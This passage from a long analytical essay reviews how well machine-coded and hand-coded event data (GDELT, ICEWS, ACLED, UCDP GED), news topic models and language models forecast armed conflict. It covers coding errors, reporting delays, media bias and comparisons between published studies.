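ACLED's researchers have made the broadest criticism of machine coding. In ACLED's *Working Paper* (2019), Clionadh Raleigh and Roudabeh Kishi compared ACLED with GDELT, ICEWS, UCDP GED and two other datasets, and argued that differences in definitions, coding rules and sources can produce drastically different pictures of the same conflict. ACLED cites their paper for the claims that automated projects record duplicates and false positives, have little human oversight and mostly collect reports in English. The evidence above supports the complaint about errors. The language complaint applies less to GDELT, which covers about 100 languages.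 Raleigh founded ACLED, and she and Kishi set out to show its advantages, so their comparison isn't neutral.

### Differences in the news itself

Two datasets can also disagree because they start from different articles, even if neither contains coding errors. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compared the articles that GDELT collected from January to June 2023 with those in Common Crawl News, a free archive of news pages. The collections were similar in size, with 96.4 million articles in GDELT and 103.9 million in Common Crawl News. But GDELT's articles came from 63,325 web domains and Common Crawl News's from 27,032, and only 4,626 domains appeared in both, or 5.4% of all the domains in either collection.

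This comparison didn't test GDELT's event coding, and it probably exaggerates the difference in content. Many websites publish the same agency reports, so two collections with few domains in common could still describe most of the same events. MSN and Yahoo News, which republish other outlets' stories, are among GDELT's ten largest sources. Republication also helps explain GDELT's many duplicates.

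In *Two Tales of the World*, Kwak and An compared GDELT with Event Registry, another collection of world news. The two differed greatly in scale and sources, but their geographic coverage was surprisingly similar. Adding thousands of websites therefore may not do much to correct the uneven attention that countries receive.

### What errors do to a forecast

Errors in GDELT make forecasts worse when they vary, for example when duplication rises because foreign reporters have arrived. A model can correct for constant errors. If GDELT recorded every protest exactly three times, a model could give each record a third of the weight and make the same forecasts. If GDELT added the same number of false records every month, the model's intercept would absorb them.

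Suppose that a model has one predictor, the recorded number of protests, which is the true number plus random error. The share of the variation in the outcome that the model can explain is then

R²(recorded) = R²(true) × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

where V is the variance. If the true number of protests explains 10% of the variation in next month's violence, and errors account for half of the variance in the recorded number, the recorded number explains only 5%. Perfect coding would double the contribution of event data in this example. But if the true number adds nothing to what a forecaster already knows from past violence, perfect coding won't add anything either.

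Bad coding could therefore make a useful signal look weak, but a weak result alone doesn't show that a useful signal exists. The earlier results also aren't limited to GDELT, since Herlé used ICEWS and found no clear gain from event data.

Researchers can try to model the errors instead of removing them. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, describe a method by Cornelius Fritz and colleagues that treats recorded events as a mixture of real and spurious ones and estimates the probability that each is real. Ignoring the spurious events could bias the estimated effects in data on the Syrian civil war.

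The most direct way to test whether GDELT's errors are to blame would be to replace GDELT with a more accurate dataset and change nothing else in the model. Halkia, Ferri and colleagues (2020) came closest to this in *Conflict Event Modelling*. They fitted the same kind of neural network to GDELT and to ICEWS, with a separate model for each country. The models used each CAMEO type's and class's share of all events to forecast the share of material conflict in the following month.

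They reported results for five countries that had gone through a major crisis. They calculated the forecast error for March 2019 and checked whether the model would have raised an alarm for the month each crisis began. An alarm meant that the forecast share of material conflict was unusually high compared with recent months. They also tried a version of GDELT limited to reports with more than 100 mentions.

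| Country and crisis | Error with ICEWS | Error with GDELT | Alarm with ICEWS | Alarm with GDELT | Alarm with filtered GDELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, February 2011 | 0.215 | 0.089 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt, January 2011 | 0.119 | 0.059 | No | No | Yes |
| Sudan, December 2018 | 0.097 | 0.041 | No | No | Yes |
| Maldives, February 2018 | 0.210 | 0.071 | No | No | No |
| Nicaragua, April 2018 | 0.147 | 0.063 | Yes | No | No |

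GDELT had the smaller forecast error in all five countries, despite its record of coding errors. Halkia and colleagues attribute this to its larger amount of data. However, each model apparently forecast the share of material conflict in its own dataset, so the errors don't show which dataset better predicts real violence.

GDELT's share of material conflict may be easier to forecast simply because GDELT has more records. Suppose the underlying share is always 20%. Random variation alone would give the monthly share a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in a dataset with 25 events a month, but only 0.8 points in one with 2,500. A model could have a much smaller error with the larger dataset even if most of the additional records were duplicates.

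The alarms are more interesting because the crises were real events outside both datasets. Unfiltered GDELT and ICEWS each detected one of the five crises, and filtered GDELT detected three. This is some evidence that removing noise helps. But Halkia and colleagues did not report how many false alarms there were in quiet months, and a system that raised an alarm every month would have detected all five crises. They also fitted the models to a random half of the data, so the training data could include months after a crisis. They acknowledge that the filter can remove real events in countries with a repressed local press and little foreign coverage.

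A convincing test would use the same model to forecast deaths in UCDP GED twice, once with GDELT as input and once with ICEWS or a cleaned version of GDELT. Without such a test, it remains unclear how much of GDELT's weak forecasting performance comes from coding errors.

### Delays and revisions

GDELT's main advantage over hand-coded data is speed. It updates every 15 minutes, while ACLED publishes weekly and UCDP releases preliminary data monthly. ACLED and UCDP also later add events to periods they have already covered.

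Razakason and colleagues measured how long events in Africa take to appear in ACLED by downloading the dataset every Sunday from June 2024 to June 2025. More than half of the events appeared within two weeks, about 84% within 20 weeks and 90% within 100. Many of the long delays came from batches of historical events that ACLED had added all at once.

The most recent week can therefore look much quieter than it was. On 30 June 2024, ACLED listed 445 events for the week of 17 June. By December, it listed 870 for that same week.

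Suppose violence is steady at 870 events a week. At the end of June, a forecaster has almost complete figures for the spring but only 445 events for the latest full week. A model trained on complete data will treat this as a sudden fall of almost half. When researchers test the same model years later, they normally give it all 870 events, so it seems to perform better than it could have in June.

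A retrospective test can therefore make hand-coded sources look more useful than they would be in real use, because it gives the model information that no forecaster had at the time and removes the advantage of GDELT's speed. Attinà and colleagues found that GDELT slightly increased forecast errors in such a test, on years for which UCDP had had time to complete its data. In real use GDELT might have helped, or at least done less harm, but the published results don't show how large the difference would be.

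The delays vary, so forecasters can't correct for them by multiplying every recent count by the same number. Razakason and colleagues found that protests and deadlier events tended to appear sooner, as did events in democracies. Sudan's events were concentrated in the first five weeks, while Cameroon's were most likely to appear after about 13 weeks. Doubling both countries' latest counts would therefore overestimate the violence in Sudan relative to Cameroon. Epidemiologists correct delayed case counts with a method called nowcasting, and Razakason and colleagues intend their results as a basis for doing the same with conflict data.

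A fair test of event data would give the model the versions of ACLED and UCDP that existed on the date of each forecast. Researchers can do this only if someone saved those versions. ACLED's timestamps can't replace saved versions, because a timestamp changes whenever ACLED edits any detail of the event.

In November 2025, ACLED added 4,603 events dating from January 2018 to October 2023 to its data on Israel and Palestine, all from a single source, Quds News Network (ACLED, *Data update*, 2025). The events included only 14 new deaths, so adding them would barely have changed a model that used deaths but could have changed one that used event counts a lot.

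ACLED's hand-coded counts, like GDELT's counts, can also rise because a new source has been added. In Somalia, according to ACLED's list of known data gaps, a local network that began supplying information in June 2025 increased the number of events recorded each week by about 50%. Data from before that month don't include the network's reports. In a model fitted to data from both periods, better reporting could therefore appear as an escalation.

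### Reporting bias in the forecast target

UCDP and ACLED also rely heavily on the news, so the record forecasters use to test their models has gaps too. Razakason and colleagues review research on these gaps, including Nils Weidmann's comparison of UCDP GED with US military records from Afghanistan. Reports from remote or dangerous areas often named only a district or province, although casualty figures were fairly reliable.

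Öberg (2025), the director of UCDP, explains in *Measurement Sophistry* how these gaps arise. Local reporters cover a small event because their audience cares about it, but national and international outlets pick up the story only if their own audiences do. Large, deadly events are reported most widely. Events in which nobody dies often go unreported, especially those that involve little coercion.

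This is a problem for the timing argument, because many of the early signs that event data are supposed to capture are not lethal. Öberg cites a study that compared ACLED with the records of the UN peacekeeping mission in Darfur. Both recorded troop movements, but none of the movements appeared in both sets of records. ACLED draws on more local sources than most datasets do, so better software alone is unlikely to let GDELT recover these events from the news.

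GDELT can look better at forecasting conflict than it is because GDELT and UCDP both draw on news reports, so GDELT's event counts and UCDP's recorded deaths both tend to rise where there are more reporters. GDELT can also look worse than it is when UCDP misses deaths. If GDELT contains early signs of fighting in a region and reporters then leave, UCDP may record no deaths there, and a correct warning is counted as a false alarm.

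The choice of forecasting target also matters, because hand-coded datasets can differ widely. For Mexico in 2021, ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP GED recorded 28, even though UCDP GED recorded more than twice as many deaths in total. UCDP GED classifies fighting between drug cartels as non-state conflict, and most of the deaths it recorded probably fell into that category. A count of killings in GDELT could therefore help forecast civilian deaths in one dataset but not in the other.

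Öberg argues that such differences aren't errors, because UCDP set out to measure three specific kinds of deadly violence rather than political violence in general, and a researcher who studies civil war needs a measure that excludes other violence. Öberg was replying to criticism from ACLED's researchers and has an obvious interest in the dispute, but the argument is sound. It also means that ACLED and UCDP GED can't serve as a single standard for judging GDELT's accuracy.

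### ICEWS, POLECAT and GDELT Cloud

Forecasters can no longer use ICEWS for current conflicts because its public updates ended in April 2023. Studies that used it can still show whether event data were useful in the past, but forecasters would need another dataset to run the studies' models today.

POLECAT (Political Event Classification, Attributes, and Types) is the successor to ICEWS. Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation* describes a machine-learning system that codes news in seven languages from more than a thousand sources. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, developed it. POLECAT links actors to their Wikipedia articles, which should reduce its dependence on hand-built dictionaries. That dependence made ICEWS miss the Congolese rebel leader Laurent Nkunda in some years.

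POLECAT also replaces CAMEO with the PLOVER scheme, which a group of government, academic and non-governmental researchers began developing around 2018, according to slides by Schrodt (2023). Because the categories and the software changed, a forecaster can't simply append POLECAT's counts to an ICEWS series. A jump in 2023 could reflect the new system rather than a change in events.

GDELT's original event records still use CAMEO, but a newer service, GDELT Cloud, turns GDELT's stream of articles into records that follow ACLED's categories. GDELT Cloud's *What is Conflict Data?* explains that the software groups articles into stories and then generates events from each story. This could reduce duplication, since ten articles about one battle should end up in the same story. GDELT Cloud would probably code the Kano arrests as "Protest with intervention", as ACLED would.

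GDELT Cloud uses ACLED's categories but none of its data, and its conflict coding is still in beta. The shared categories don't make its records as accurate as ACLED's, because software still codes what happened and where. The sensible first test would be to read the articles behind a few thousand records, as Halkia and colleagues did, and then compare the counts with ACLED's.

Hand-coded data are changing too. Tom Hart, who oversees data collection at ACLED, wrote in November 2025 that costs, funding limits, demands for faster data and shrinking access to sources were putting pressure on how it works. ACLED has responded partly by expanding its local networks, using AI selectively and tagging reports automatically. If this automation continues, the main difference between hand-coded and machine-coded data will increasingly be how much people check them.

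## Whether counting events throws away the useful information

Even perfectly coded event data leave out most of what a news article contains. A report on the Kano arrests might mention that food prices had doubled and that traders were closing their shops. CAMEO would record the arrests as one coercion event and probably omit the prices and the shops. Adding up events by month then removes their order and, in many models, the actors. Some researchers therefore think that counting coded events loses useful warnings contained in the news.

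### Event counts on a map

The smallest change to ordinary counts is to record where the events happened. *Conflict Forecasting with Event Data and Spatio-Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks* (Brandt, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022), an entry in the 2020 VIEWS competition, counted the ICEWS events of each of the 20 CAMEO types in every month and every 55-km square of Africa. These are still counts, and they don't include the actors, but the model can also learn from events in nearby squares.

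It does so with a graph convolution, which updates all the squares at once:

H′ = max(0, D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W)

Here H holds the variables for every square, A records which squares touch, and I links each square to itself. D holds the number of links each square has, and W contains weights that the model learns. A square away from the coast has eight neighbours, so it and each neighbour count for 1/9 of the average. If one neighbour had 18 protests and the other eight squares had none, the average is 2. The model then multiplies the averages by W and replaces negative results with zero. After three repetitions, the result for each square depends on squares up to three away in each direction, or about 165 km.

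Another layer does something similar over time, computing weighted sums of three consecutive months, again with learned weights. For example, weights of -1, 0 and 1 would detect a rise. If the monthly counts of protests were 2, 5 and 10, the sum would be 8. Brandt and colleagues also tried replacing this layer with an LSTM, a network that processes the months in order and carries information forward from earlier ones.

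They compared both networks with a random forest that used 48 variables from VIEWS, including past violence and protests. They fitted the models to data up to 2017 and tested forecasts one to six months ahead on data from January 2018 to August 2020. The table shows the average MSE over the six horizons, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Without ICEWS | With ICEWS | Change from adding ICEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
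| Random forest | 2.95 | 2.90 | -1.8% |
| Graph network with LSTM | 2.77 | 2.50 | -10.0% |
| Graph network with time convolution | 2.46 | 2.36 | -4.2% |

Changing the model reduced the error more than adding event data did. Without any event data, replacing the random forest with the best network reduced the error by 16%. Adding ICEWS to that network reduced it by another 4%.

The smaller gain could be partly luck. Without ICEWS, the best network had a lower error five months ahead (2.26) than one month ahead (2.62). Forecasting further ahead shouldn't be easier, so differences of this size probably come from chance in training. They are also larger than the average gain from ICEWS. Still, ICEWS reduced the error in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and horizon, so it probably helped a little.

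In an ablation by Brandt and colleagues, past violence and instability contributed most. The ICEWS counts were the most useful group only after the violence variables were removed, which fits the earlier argument that many event counts duplicate the record of violence.

The formula they give for their other score, the CRPS, measures the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower should be better. But they treat higher as better and conclude that ICEWS made the LSTM network worse at every horizon. If lower is better, ICEWS improved the LSTM network at all six horizons, and the simple random forest beat both networks on average.

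Brandt and colleagues entered the competition with the time-convolution network, using ICEWS data. Even with these data and a better model, their forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021 included some very large falls in violence but no large rises anywhere in Africa. The biggest rise forecast in any square was 0.86 on the log scale, which means that deaths plus one would increase by a factor of about 2.4. They also forecast a decline on the border between Mozambique and Tanzania, where violence had recently intensified.

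### Topics instead of events

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh summarise news articles with a topic model instead of coding events. They collected more than 4 million articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Economist*, LatinNews and BBC Monitor, which translates local media from around the world. They kept articles that named a country or its capital in the title or first paragraph.

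A topic model treats each article as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities:

P(word in article) = Σₖ (share of topic k in the article) × (probability of the word in topic k)

Suppose the word "troops" has a probability of 2% in a military topic and 0.01% in an economic one. In an article that is 30% military and 70% economic, the probability of "troops" is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 0.01%, or about 0.6%. The algorithm starts with the words in the articles and infers which topics, in which shares, best account for them. The researchers don't specify the topics in advance, but name them afterwards. One of the 30 topics in the study gives high probabilities to words like "kill" and "terrorist", and another to words like "worker" and "price".

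Mueller and Rauh averaged the topic shares over all the articles about a country in a month. They also computed a running total in which past shares lose 20% of their weight each month. They re-estimated the topics every month, so that no forecast used later news.

Unlike event counts, topic shares add up to 1, so they don't rise just because newspapers publish more. They also include articles that describe no action CAMEO can classify, so they can show when the news about a country shifts from trade to the army. But a topic model can't distinguish "police attack protesters" from "protesters attack police", because both contain the same words. Event data record who attacked whom.

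The study forecast the first month with at least one death in UCDP GED after a period without any. Most of these onsets are relapses, with almost 90% happening within two years of earlier violence. The risk of new violence is close to 40% in the month after violence stops, but only about 0.2% per month after ten years of peace. Mueller and Rauh call forecasting outbreaks after long periods of peace the "hard problem", and argue that these cases matter most for prevention because a first outbreak can start a long cycle of violence.

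They fitted random forests to three sets of variables and made monthly forecasts from 2005 to 2020, using only earlier data each time. These are the AUCs:

| Onsets | Past violence only | News topics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| After ten years of peace | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Across all conflict onsets, adding news did not improve forecasts based on past violence. For onsets after ten years of peace, it raised the AUC from little better than guessing to 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.86.

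That gain looks larger than it should because past violence is a very weak baseline for these countries. The variables recorded only the time since a country last had a month with at least 1, 50 or 500 deaths. Among countries that have been peaceful for a decade, they do little more than distinguish 12 years of peace from 25.

An earlier version of the study, from 2019, used quarterly data and included a tougher baseline, which added infant mortality, political institutions, discrimination against ethnic groups and conflicts in neighbouring countries to past violence. For a first death after ten years of peace, this baseline had an AUC of 0.66, while the model using news topics and past violence had 0.81. For armed conflict, which the study defined as at least 50 deaths in a quarter, the AUCs were 0.75 and 0.80. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so news is probably better than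 structural variables for predicting first deaths, but its advantage for armed conflict is uncertain.

### Topics against ICEWS counts

The 2019 version also contains the most useful test for this question. Mueller and Rauh replaced the topics with more than 40 ICEWS variables and kept the same kind of model, the same targets and the same data on past violence. The ICEWS variables were counts of each of the 20 CAMEO event types within a country, separate counts of events involving the government, a count of protests, and average CAMEO codes.

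| Onset | Topics | ICEWS | Topics and ICEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one death, all cases | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| At least one death, after ten years of peace | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| At least 50 deaths, all cases | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| At least 50 deaths, after ten years without armed conflict | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

(All the models in the table also include past violence.)

Topics were clearly better than event counts only in the row for a first death after ten years of peace. For armed conflict, the two were about equal, and using both gave the highest AUC. Mueller and Rauh suggest that ICEWS captures situations that might escalate, while the risk of a first death is too diffuse for event counts to detect. That seems plausible, because a single terrorist attack counts as an onset in this test, and there may be no public confrontation beforehand for ICEWS to record.

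The results are also fairly favorable to event data. In the study's main test, forecasts based only on past violence had AUCs of 0.42 for first deaths in the hard cases and 0.66 for armed conflict. With ICEWS, the AUCs were 0.69 and 0.79. The two tests cover slightly different periods, so the gains are approximate. But the baseline for armed conflict included whether a country already had any deadly violence, so ICEWS apparently added information beyond a simple record of low-level fighting. An indicator for any deaths is still much cruder than the monthly death tolls in the VIEWS data.

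Several differences other than event coding could explain why topics did better on first deaths. The topics were measured as shares, but most of the ICEWS variables were raw counts, which depend on the amount of news. There were also more than 40 ICEWS variables, compared with 15 topics and a word count, so the model using ICEWS had more chances to overfit. Overfitting seems to have been a real problem, since adding ICEWS to the topics reduced the AUC for first deaths from 0.81 to 0.74, and using 50 topics instead of 15 also made those forecasts worse.

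The topics and events also came from different articles. More than three-quarters of the articles behind the topics came from BBC Monitor, so part of the topics' advantage could come from its translations of local media. A fairer comparison would extract both topics and events from the same articles and reduce the events to a similar number of variables. Mueller and Rauh suggest applying the same kind of automatic summary to event data.

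### Warnings before an onset

Like the AUCs for event counts, these AUCs pool countries, so topics could score well just by identifying which countries are dangerous. For example, news about Germany probably contains more economics every month than news about a fragile state.

Mueller and Rauh therefore checked how their forecasts changed within countries. The risk estimated from news alone rose relative to the country's average over the two years before an onset. The share of news about the military also rose before armed conflicts, while the share about economics fell. This is better evidence about timing than the nearly flat forecasts of Ward and colleagues.

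The rise was at most a few percentage points, though, and it is an average over all onsets, including those in countries with recent violence. In those countries, some of the extra military news could describe fighting that was already resuming. And because topic shares add up to 1, more writing about the military leaves a smaller share for everything else, so the fall in economic news is not a separate warning.

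The forecasts also raised many false alarms. For countries that had been peaceful for ten years, only 10% to 20% of the year-ahead warnings were correct at thresholds that caught between a tenth and half of the onsets.

Mueller and Rauh also entered the 2020 VIEWS competition with a model that used past violence and news topics. They report in *Using past violence and current news to predict changes in violence* (2022) that the model relied largely on past violence, and that news contributed meaningfully to predicting rare outbreaks in previously peaceful countries. Their onset forecasts showed the same pattern, although the competition's target was the change in deaths.

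### News topics in monthly use

The public website conflictforecast.org now uses Mueller and Rauh's method to publish monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes two versions, one that uses only news topics and population and one that adds past violence. The news version usually comes out in the first week of the month, but the version with past violence has to wait for UCDP's figures, which appear around the 20th.

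Data on past violence still improve forecasts after several years of peace. In countries with more than five peaceful years, forecasts of armed conflict within the next year had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.83 with news alone and between 0.84 and 0.86 with past violence added. The comparison has no model without news, so it doesn't show how much news adds to past violence.

The website also forecasts the number of deaths per person, and the two versions make very different mistakes in these forecasts. Mueller and colleagues sorted countries into four levels of violence and checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted moves to a higher or lower level over three months.

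| What happened | Cases | Correct with news only | Correct with past violence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise to a higher level | 1,345 | 82% | 71% |
| No change of level | 21,344 | 52% | 87% |
| Fall to a lower level | 1,201 | 19% | 7% |

The news version caught about 150 more escalations, but it also wrongly predicted a change in about 7,500 more cases in which nothing changed, so these counts don't show that news is better at detecting escalation. To compare the two versions fairly, Mueller and colleagues would need to set them to raise the same number of alarms.

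According to the website, topics should work better than event coding when the signs of conflict, and especially the signs of peace, are hard to foresee. The designers of a coding scheme have to decide in advance which actions matter. This is a good reason to try topics, but the website's forecasts don't test whether they work better than event coding, because neither version uses coded events.

### Reading about pairs of armed opponents

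Topics don't record who is fighting whom. Croicu and von der Maase (2025), in *From newswire to nexus*, try to keep this information by forecasting conflict between pairs of armed opponents, such as a government and a particular rebel group, directly from the text of articles. They argue that a conflict escalates because of what its armed groups decide to do, and that squares on a map are only a rough substitute for those groups.

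Croicu and von der Maase began with 2.16 million newswire articles from 2015 to early 2023 that contained words such as "kill", "wound" or "massacre". They labelled 54,669 of these by the pair of opponents each was about, matching headlines to those of articles that UCDP's coders had already used as sources. They then trained a small language model, ConfliBERT, on the labelled articles and used it to label the rest. They kept the 273,750 articles that the model assigned to one of the 25 most-reported pairs with a probability of at least 80%.

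Next, they joined excerpts into a long digest for each pair and month. One kind of digest combined reports of deadly events with typical articles on the pair's other activities, such as negotiations. For the other kind, they searched for articles similar to each report of violence and added them as context.

To define escalation, they then fitted a smooth curve to the logarithm of each pair's monthly deaths and classified each month by the curve's slope. A steep rise was escalation, a steep fall was de-escalation, and anything between was a plateau. Months without deaths were a fourth class. Finally, they trained larger language models to estimate from a digest the probability of each class in the current month and one, three and six months later.

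They tested the models on the 15 months from January 2022. Their baseline drew at random from the classes each pair had been in over a past year. For the current month and one month ahead, DeBERTa, a medium-sized model, had almost twice the baseline's average precision and F1. It was still clearly better at three months, but barely better at six. Adding context to the digests usually helped a little. Mistral 7B did worse than the baseline at every horizon, despite having more than 20 times as many parameters as DeBERTa.

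However, the baseline makes the gain hard to interpret. As Croicu and von der Maase describe it, the baseline drew on the last 12 months of the training period, which ended in December 2021. To forecast March 2023, the language model therefore used news from February 2023, while the baseline used a record of violence that was more than a year old. Some of the gain could come from having newer information, whatever its form. The digests also included reports of the latest deadly attacks, so the language model could have learned mostly from recent violence.

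The scores for individual classes are less impressive than a doubling suggests, because they are not much better than chance. One month ahead, the average precision was 0.60 for escalation and 0.45 for de-escalation. Random guessing would score about 0.51 and 0.33, which are the shares of test cases in each class.

The study also has no model with coded events, so it can't show that reading articles is better than counting the events in them. It may understate how much text can help, because its search for words like "kill" probably missed many articles about negotiations, statements and changes in tactics, as Croicu and von der Maase point out.

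### The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge

The idea of resampling past violence came from the 2023/24 VIEWS challenge, in which teams forecast the number of deaths and the uncertainty around it. Croicu and von der Maase report that most models in competitions of this kind can't beat such a benchmark. A new model that uses news or event data can therefore beat a random forest and still do worse than a simple record of the past year. As in the 2020 competition, a high rank for an entry that used news wouldn't show that the news improved its forecasts.

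Croicu and von der Maase describe the VIEWS system as a combination of many models that draw on structural variables, past violence and news. They add that it still has trouble predicting the onset, escalation and end of conflicts. Testing the system without the news models would show how much those models contribute.

### Asking a language model for a forecast

The most direct way to forecast with a language model is to ask it what will happen. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested this in July 2026 on 22 countries, most of them with active conflicts. The task was to predict whether deaths over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level.

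Nemkova measured how much attention the media paid to each conflict by dividing the number of distinct web addresses of conflict articles in GDELT by the number of events in ACLED. There were 0.29 articles per event in Myanmar, 4.2 in Ukraine and 63.9 in Israel. Nemkova did not use GDELT to make forecasts, so the results don't show whether it helps to predict violence.

In the first test, the language models received only the country's name and the dates, so they had to rely on their training. In the second, they also received three monthly counts of ACLED events. Nemkova compared the models with a logistic regression that used 11 variables on recent violence, such as the number of deaths and whether they were increasing. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were escalations.

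| Forecast | Information used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | None | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | Deaths and events in the latest 30 days | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Country, dates and ACLED counts | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | Country, dates and ACLED counts | 0.168 |

Without the counts, the models' predictions varied mostly by country rather than by month, a weakness that structural variables share. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage per event, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed all five escalations there.

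Adding ACLED counts made both language models worse overall. Nemkova concludes that the problem is how language models interpret the data, since a logistic regression using the same source did much better. But the regression had more useful data, including deaths and events from the latest 30 days, while the language models got only event counts for the three months before that. The regression had also been trained on 968 earlier cases, and the language models were given no examples. A fairer test would give the regression only the same three counts.

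The counts may also have made the models' predictions worse because of how the study defined escalation. After a month with many deaths, deaths have to rise even further to count as another escalation. A simple rule that predicted escalation whenever deaths had just risen sharply had an F1 of about 0.31, lower than the F1 from always predicting escalation. A language model that predicted a rising trend would continue would make the same mistake.

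Both models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test is evidence against asking an older model to forecast from a few numbers, but Nemkova didn't give the models any news articles, so it doesn't show whether reading the news would help.

But uneven media attention is a problem for topics and digests as well as event counts, because any model that relies on news has much less coverage of Myanmar than of Israel.

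### Better information or better models

Mueller and Rauh's comparison with ICEWS is still the clearest evidence that news contains more information than event counts do, because it used the same kind of model for both. The advantage of news topics in predicting first deaths is unlikely to come just from the choice of algorithm. Using news topics alone, Mueller and Rauh tried five methods, from logistic regression to neural networks, and all had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.84 for first deaths after ten years of peace.

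The choice of model mattered more once they added past violence. The random forest's AUC was then 0.83, but the logistic regression's fell to 0.68. A random forest can separate countries with recent violence from those without, and then use the news mainly for the peaceful ones. Logistic regression gives each topic the same weight in every country unless a researcher specifies otherwise. Some apparent failures of news or event data could therefore come from models that give the data as much weight where they don't help as where they do.

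The evidence favours news topics over coded events only for predicting the first deaths in countries that have long been peaceful, and it comes mainly from one comparison that used different articles for the two methods. Topics and event counts predicted armed conflict about equally well, and using both may be best. For conflicts already under way, a better model improved Brandt and colleagues' forecasts more than event data did, and none of these studies compared article text with events coded from the same text.

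## The case that event data help explain conflicts

Attinà and colleagues would keep GDELT in their model even though it made their forecasts slightly worse on average. They want a forecasting model to show why violence is rising or falling as well as predict it, and they think event data help with the explanation.

Attinà and colleagues base their argument on a model that selects its own variables for each country. If this works, the variables it keeps describe what drives the conflict there. But the model can select only from the data it is given. If those data cover only income, political institutions and past deaths, the description will leave out threats and protests, however much they mattered. The researchers therefore accept a marginal loss of accuracy for a fuller description, and suggest weighing the two case by case.

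### Why officials might accept the loss

Murphy, Sharpe and Huang (2024) make a similar argument from the point of view of governments and peacekeepers in *The promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting*. They argue that officials won't trust a model enough to act if they can't tell why it predicts violence, so forecasters should emphasise interpretability "even if it comes at a slight cost of accuracy".

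Event data are more likely than structural variables to explain a forecast by recent changes that officials can respond to. Suppose a model puts a country's risk of new violence at 20%. An official learns little if the reason is that the country is poor and had a war five years ago, because both things were true last year too. But if the risk has doubled because the army has started threatening opposition leaders, the official can raise this with the army.

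Murphy and colleagues give less support for the claim that explained forecasts lead to action. They don't compare how officials respond to forecasts with and without reasons. They also mention the Rwandan genocide of 1994 as a case in which outsiders knew that violence was likely and still failed to respond. Because the model of Attinà and colleagues came seventh in the VIEWS competition, they cite it as an example of giving up only a little accuracy for interpretability. That ranking compares whole entries, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to interpretability.

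### From selected variables to a ranking

Attinà and colleagues get from the forecasts to a description of each conflict in three steps. First, the elastic net selects variables for each country and horizon. (A LASSO might drop arms purchases because another variable rises with them, and a reader of its list would then miss a possible cause.)

Second, they fit a random forest using only the selected variables and rank those variables by importance. A common way to measure importance is to shuffle one variable's values and see how much the error grows. If shuffling past deaths raises the error from 1.0 to 1.4, and shuffling threats raises it from 1.0 to 1.1, past deaths are four times as important as threats by this measure.

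Third, they plot each country's rankings as a heatmap, with a row for each variable and a column for each month. White means the variable was not in the model that month, and red means it was the most important one. In these heatmaps, a variable typically matters for several months and then becomes less important or drops out of the model. Attinà and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects changes in what drives a conflict.

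They could do this for the 26 countries in which the elastic net had converged.

### Cameroon, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal

They discuss four countries, chosen to differ in their forecasts, their accuracy and the variables the model kept:

| Source of variables | Cameroon | Nigeria | Rwanda | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| UCDP GED | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ACLED | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
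| World Bank indicators | 16 | 31 | 0 | 4 |
| V-Dem (political regimes) | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 48 | 3 | 6 |

Cameroon is Attinà and colleagues' main example of the trade-off. Past deaths ranked highest, and three UCDP GED variables and two World Bank indicators stayed important for most months from October 2014 to December 2019. They conclude that structural conditions and the persistence of violence mainly drove the forecast. GDELT adds some detail. Its series for demands, threats and shows of force entered the model in 2015 and early 2016, and its series for assaults was present for most of the period but never ranked high. Cameroon's army was fighting Boko Haram in the north in 2015, so the threats may belong to that conflict, but the series can't confirm this because they don't include actors.

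Attinà and colleagues call the loss of accuracy in Cameroon relatively minor. In forecasts seven months ahead, GDELT raised the error by about 7%, which might be acceptable. However, their summary for Cameroon gives a loss of 0.211 and an error of 1.291. If both are averages over all horizons, GDELT raised the error by about 20%, which seems too large to call minor.

For Nigeria, the model kept 48 variables, none from GDELT and 43 from the World Bank and V-Dem. Attinà and colleagues infer that economic, demographic and political conditions were the main drivers of deaths there. The method therefore doesn't automatically attribute deaths to events.

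For Rwanda, the model used only one variable at a time. From 2014 to mid-2018, that variable was a GDELT series on what Attinà and colleagues call "contestation events". After that, it was mostly a record of past violence. They suggest that politics and some persistence of violence drove conflict in Rwanda, but add that this would need proper analysis.

Senegal's two GDELT variables both measure threats, one as a plain count and the other weighted by the Goldstein scale, so they cover only one kind of event. The model used them only in 2014 and 2015. From 2016 it used World Bank indicators instead, mainly of poverty, such as maternal mortality and stunted growth in children.

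GDELT made no difference to the error in Rwanda or Senegal, so Attinà and colleagues regard the extra information there as free.

### Countries with similar predictors

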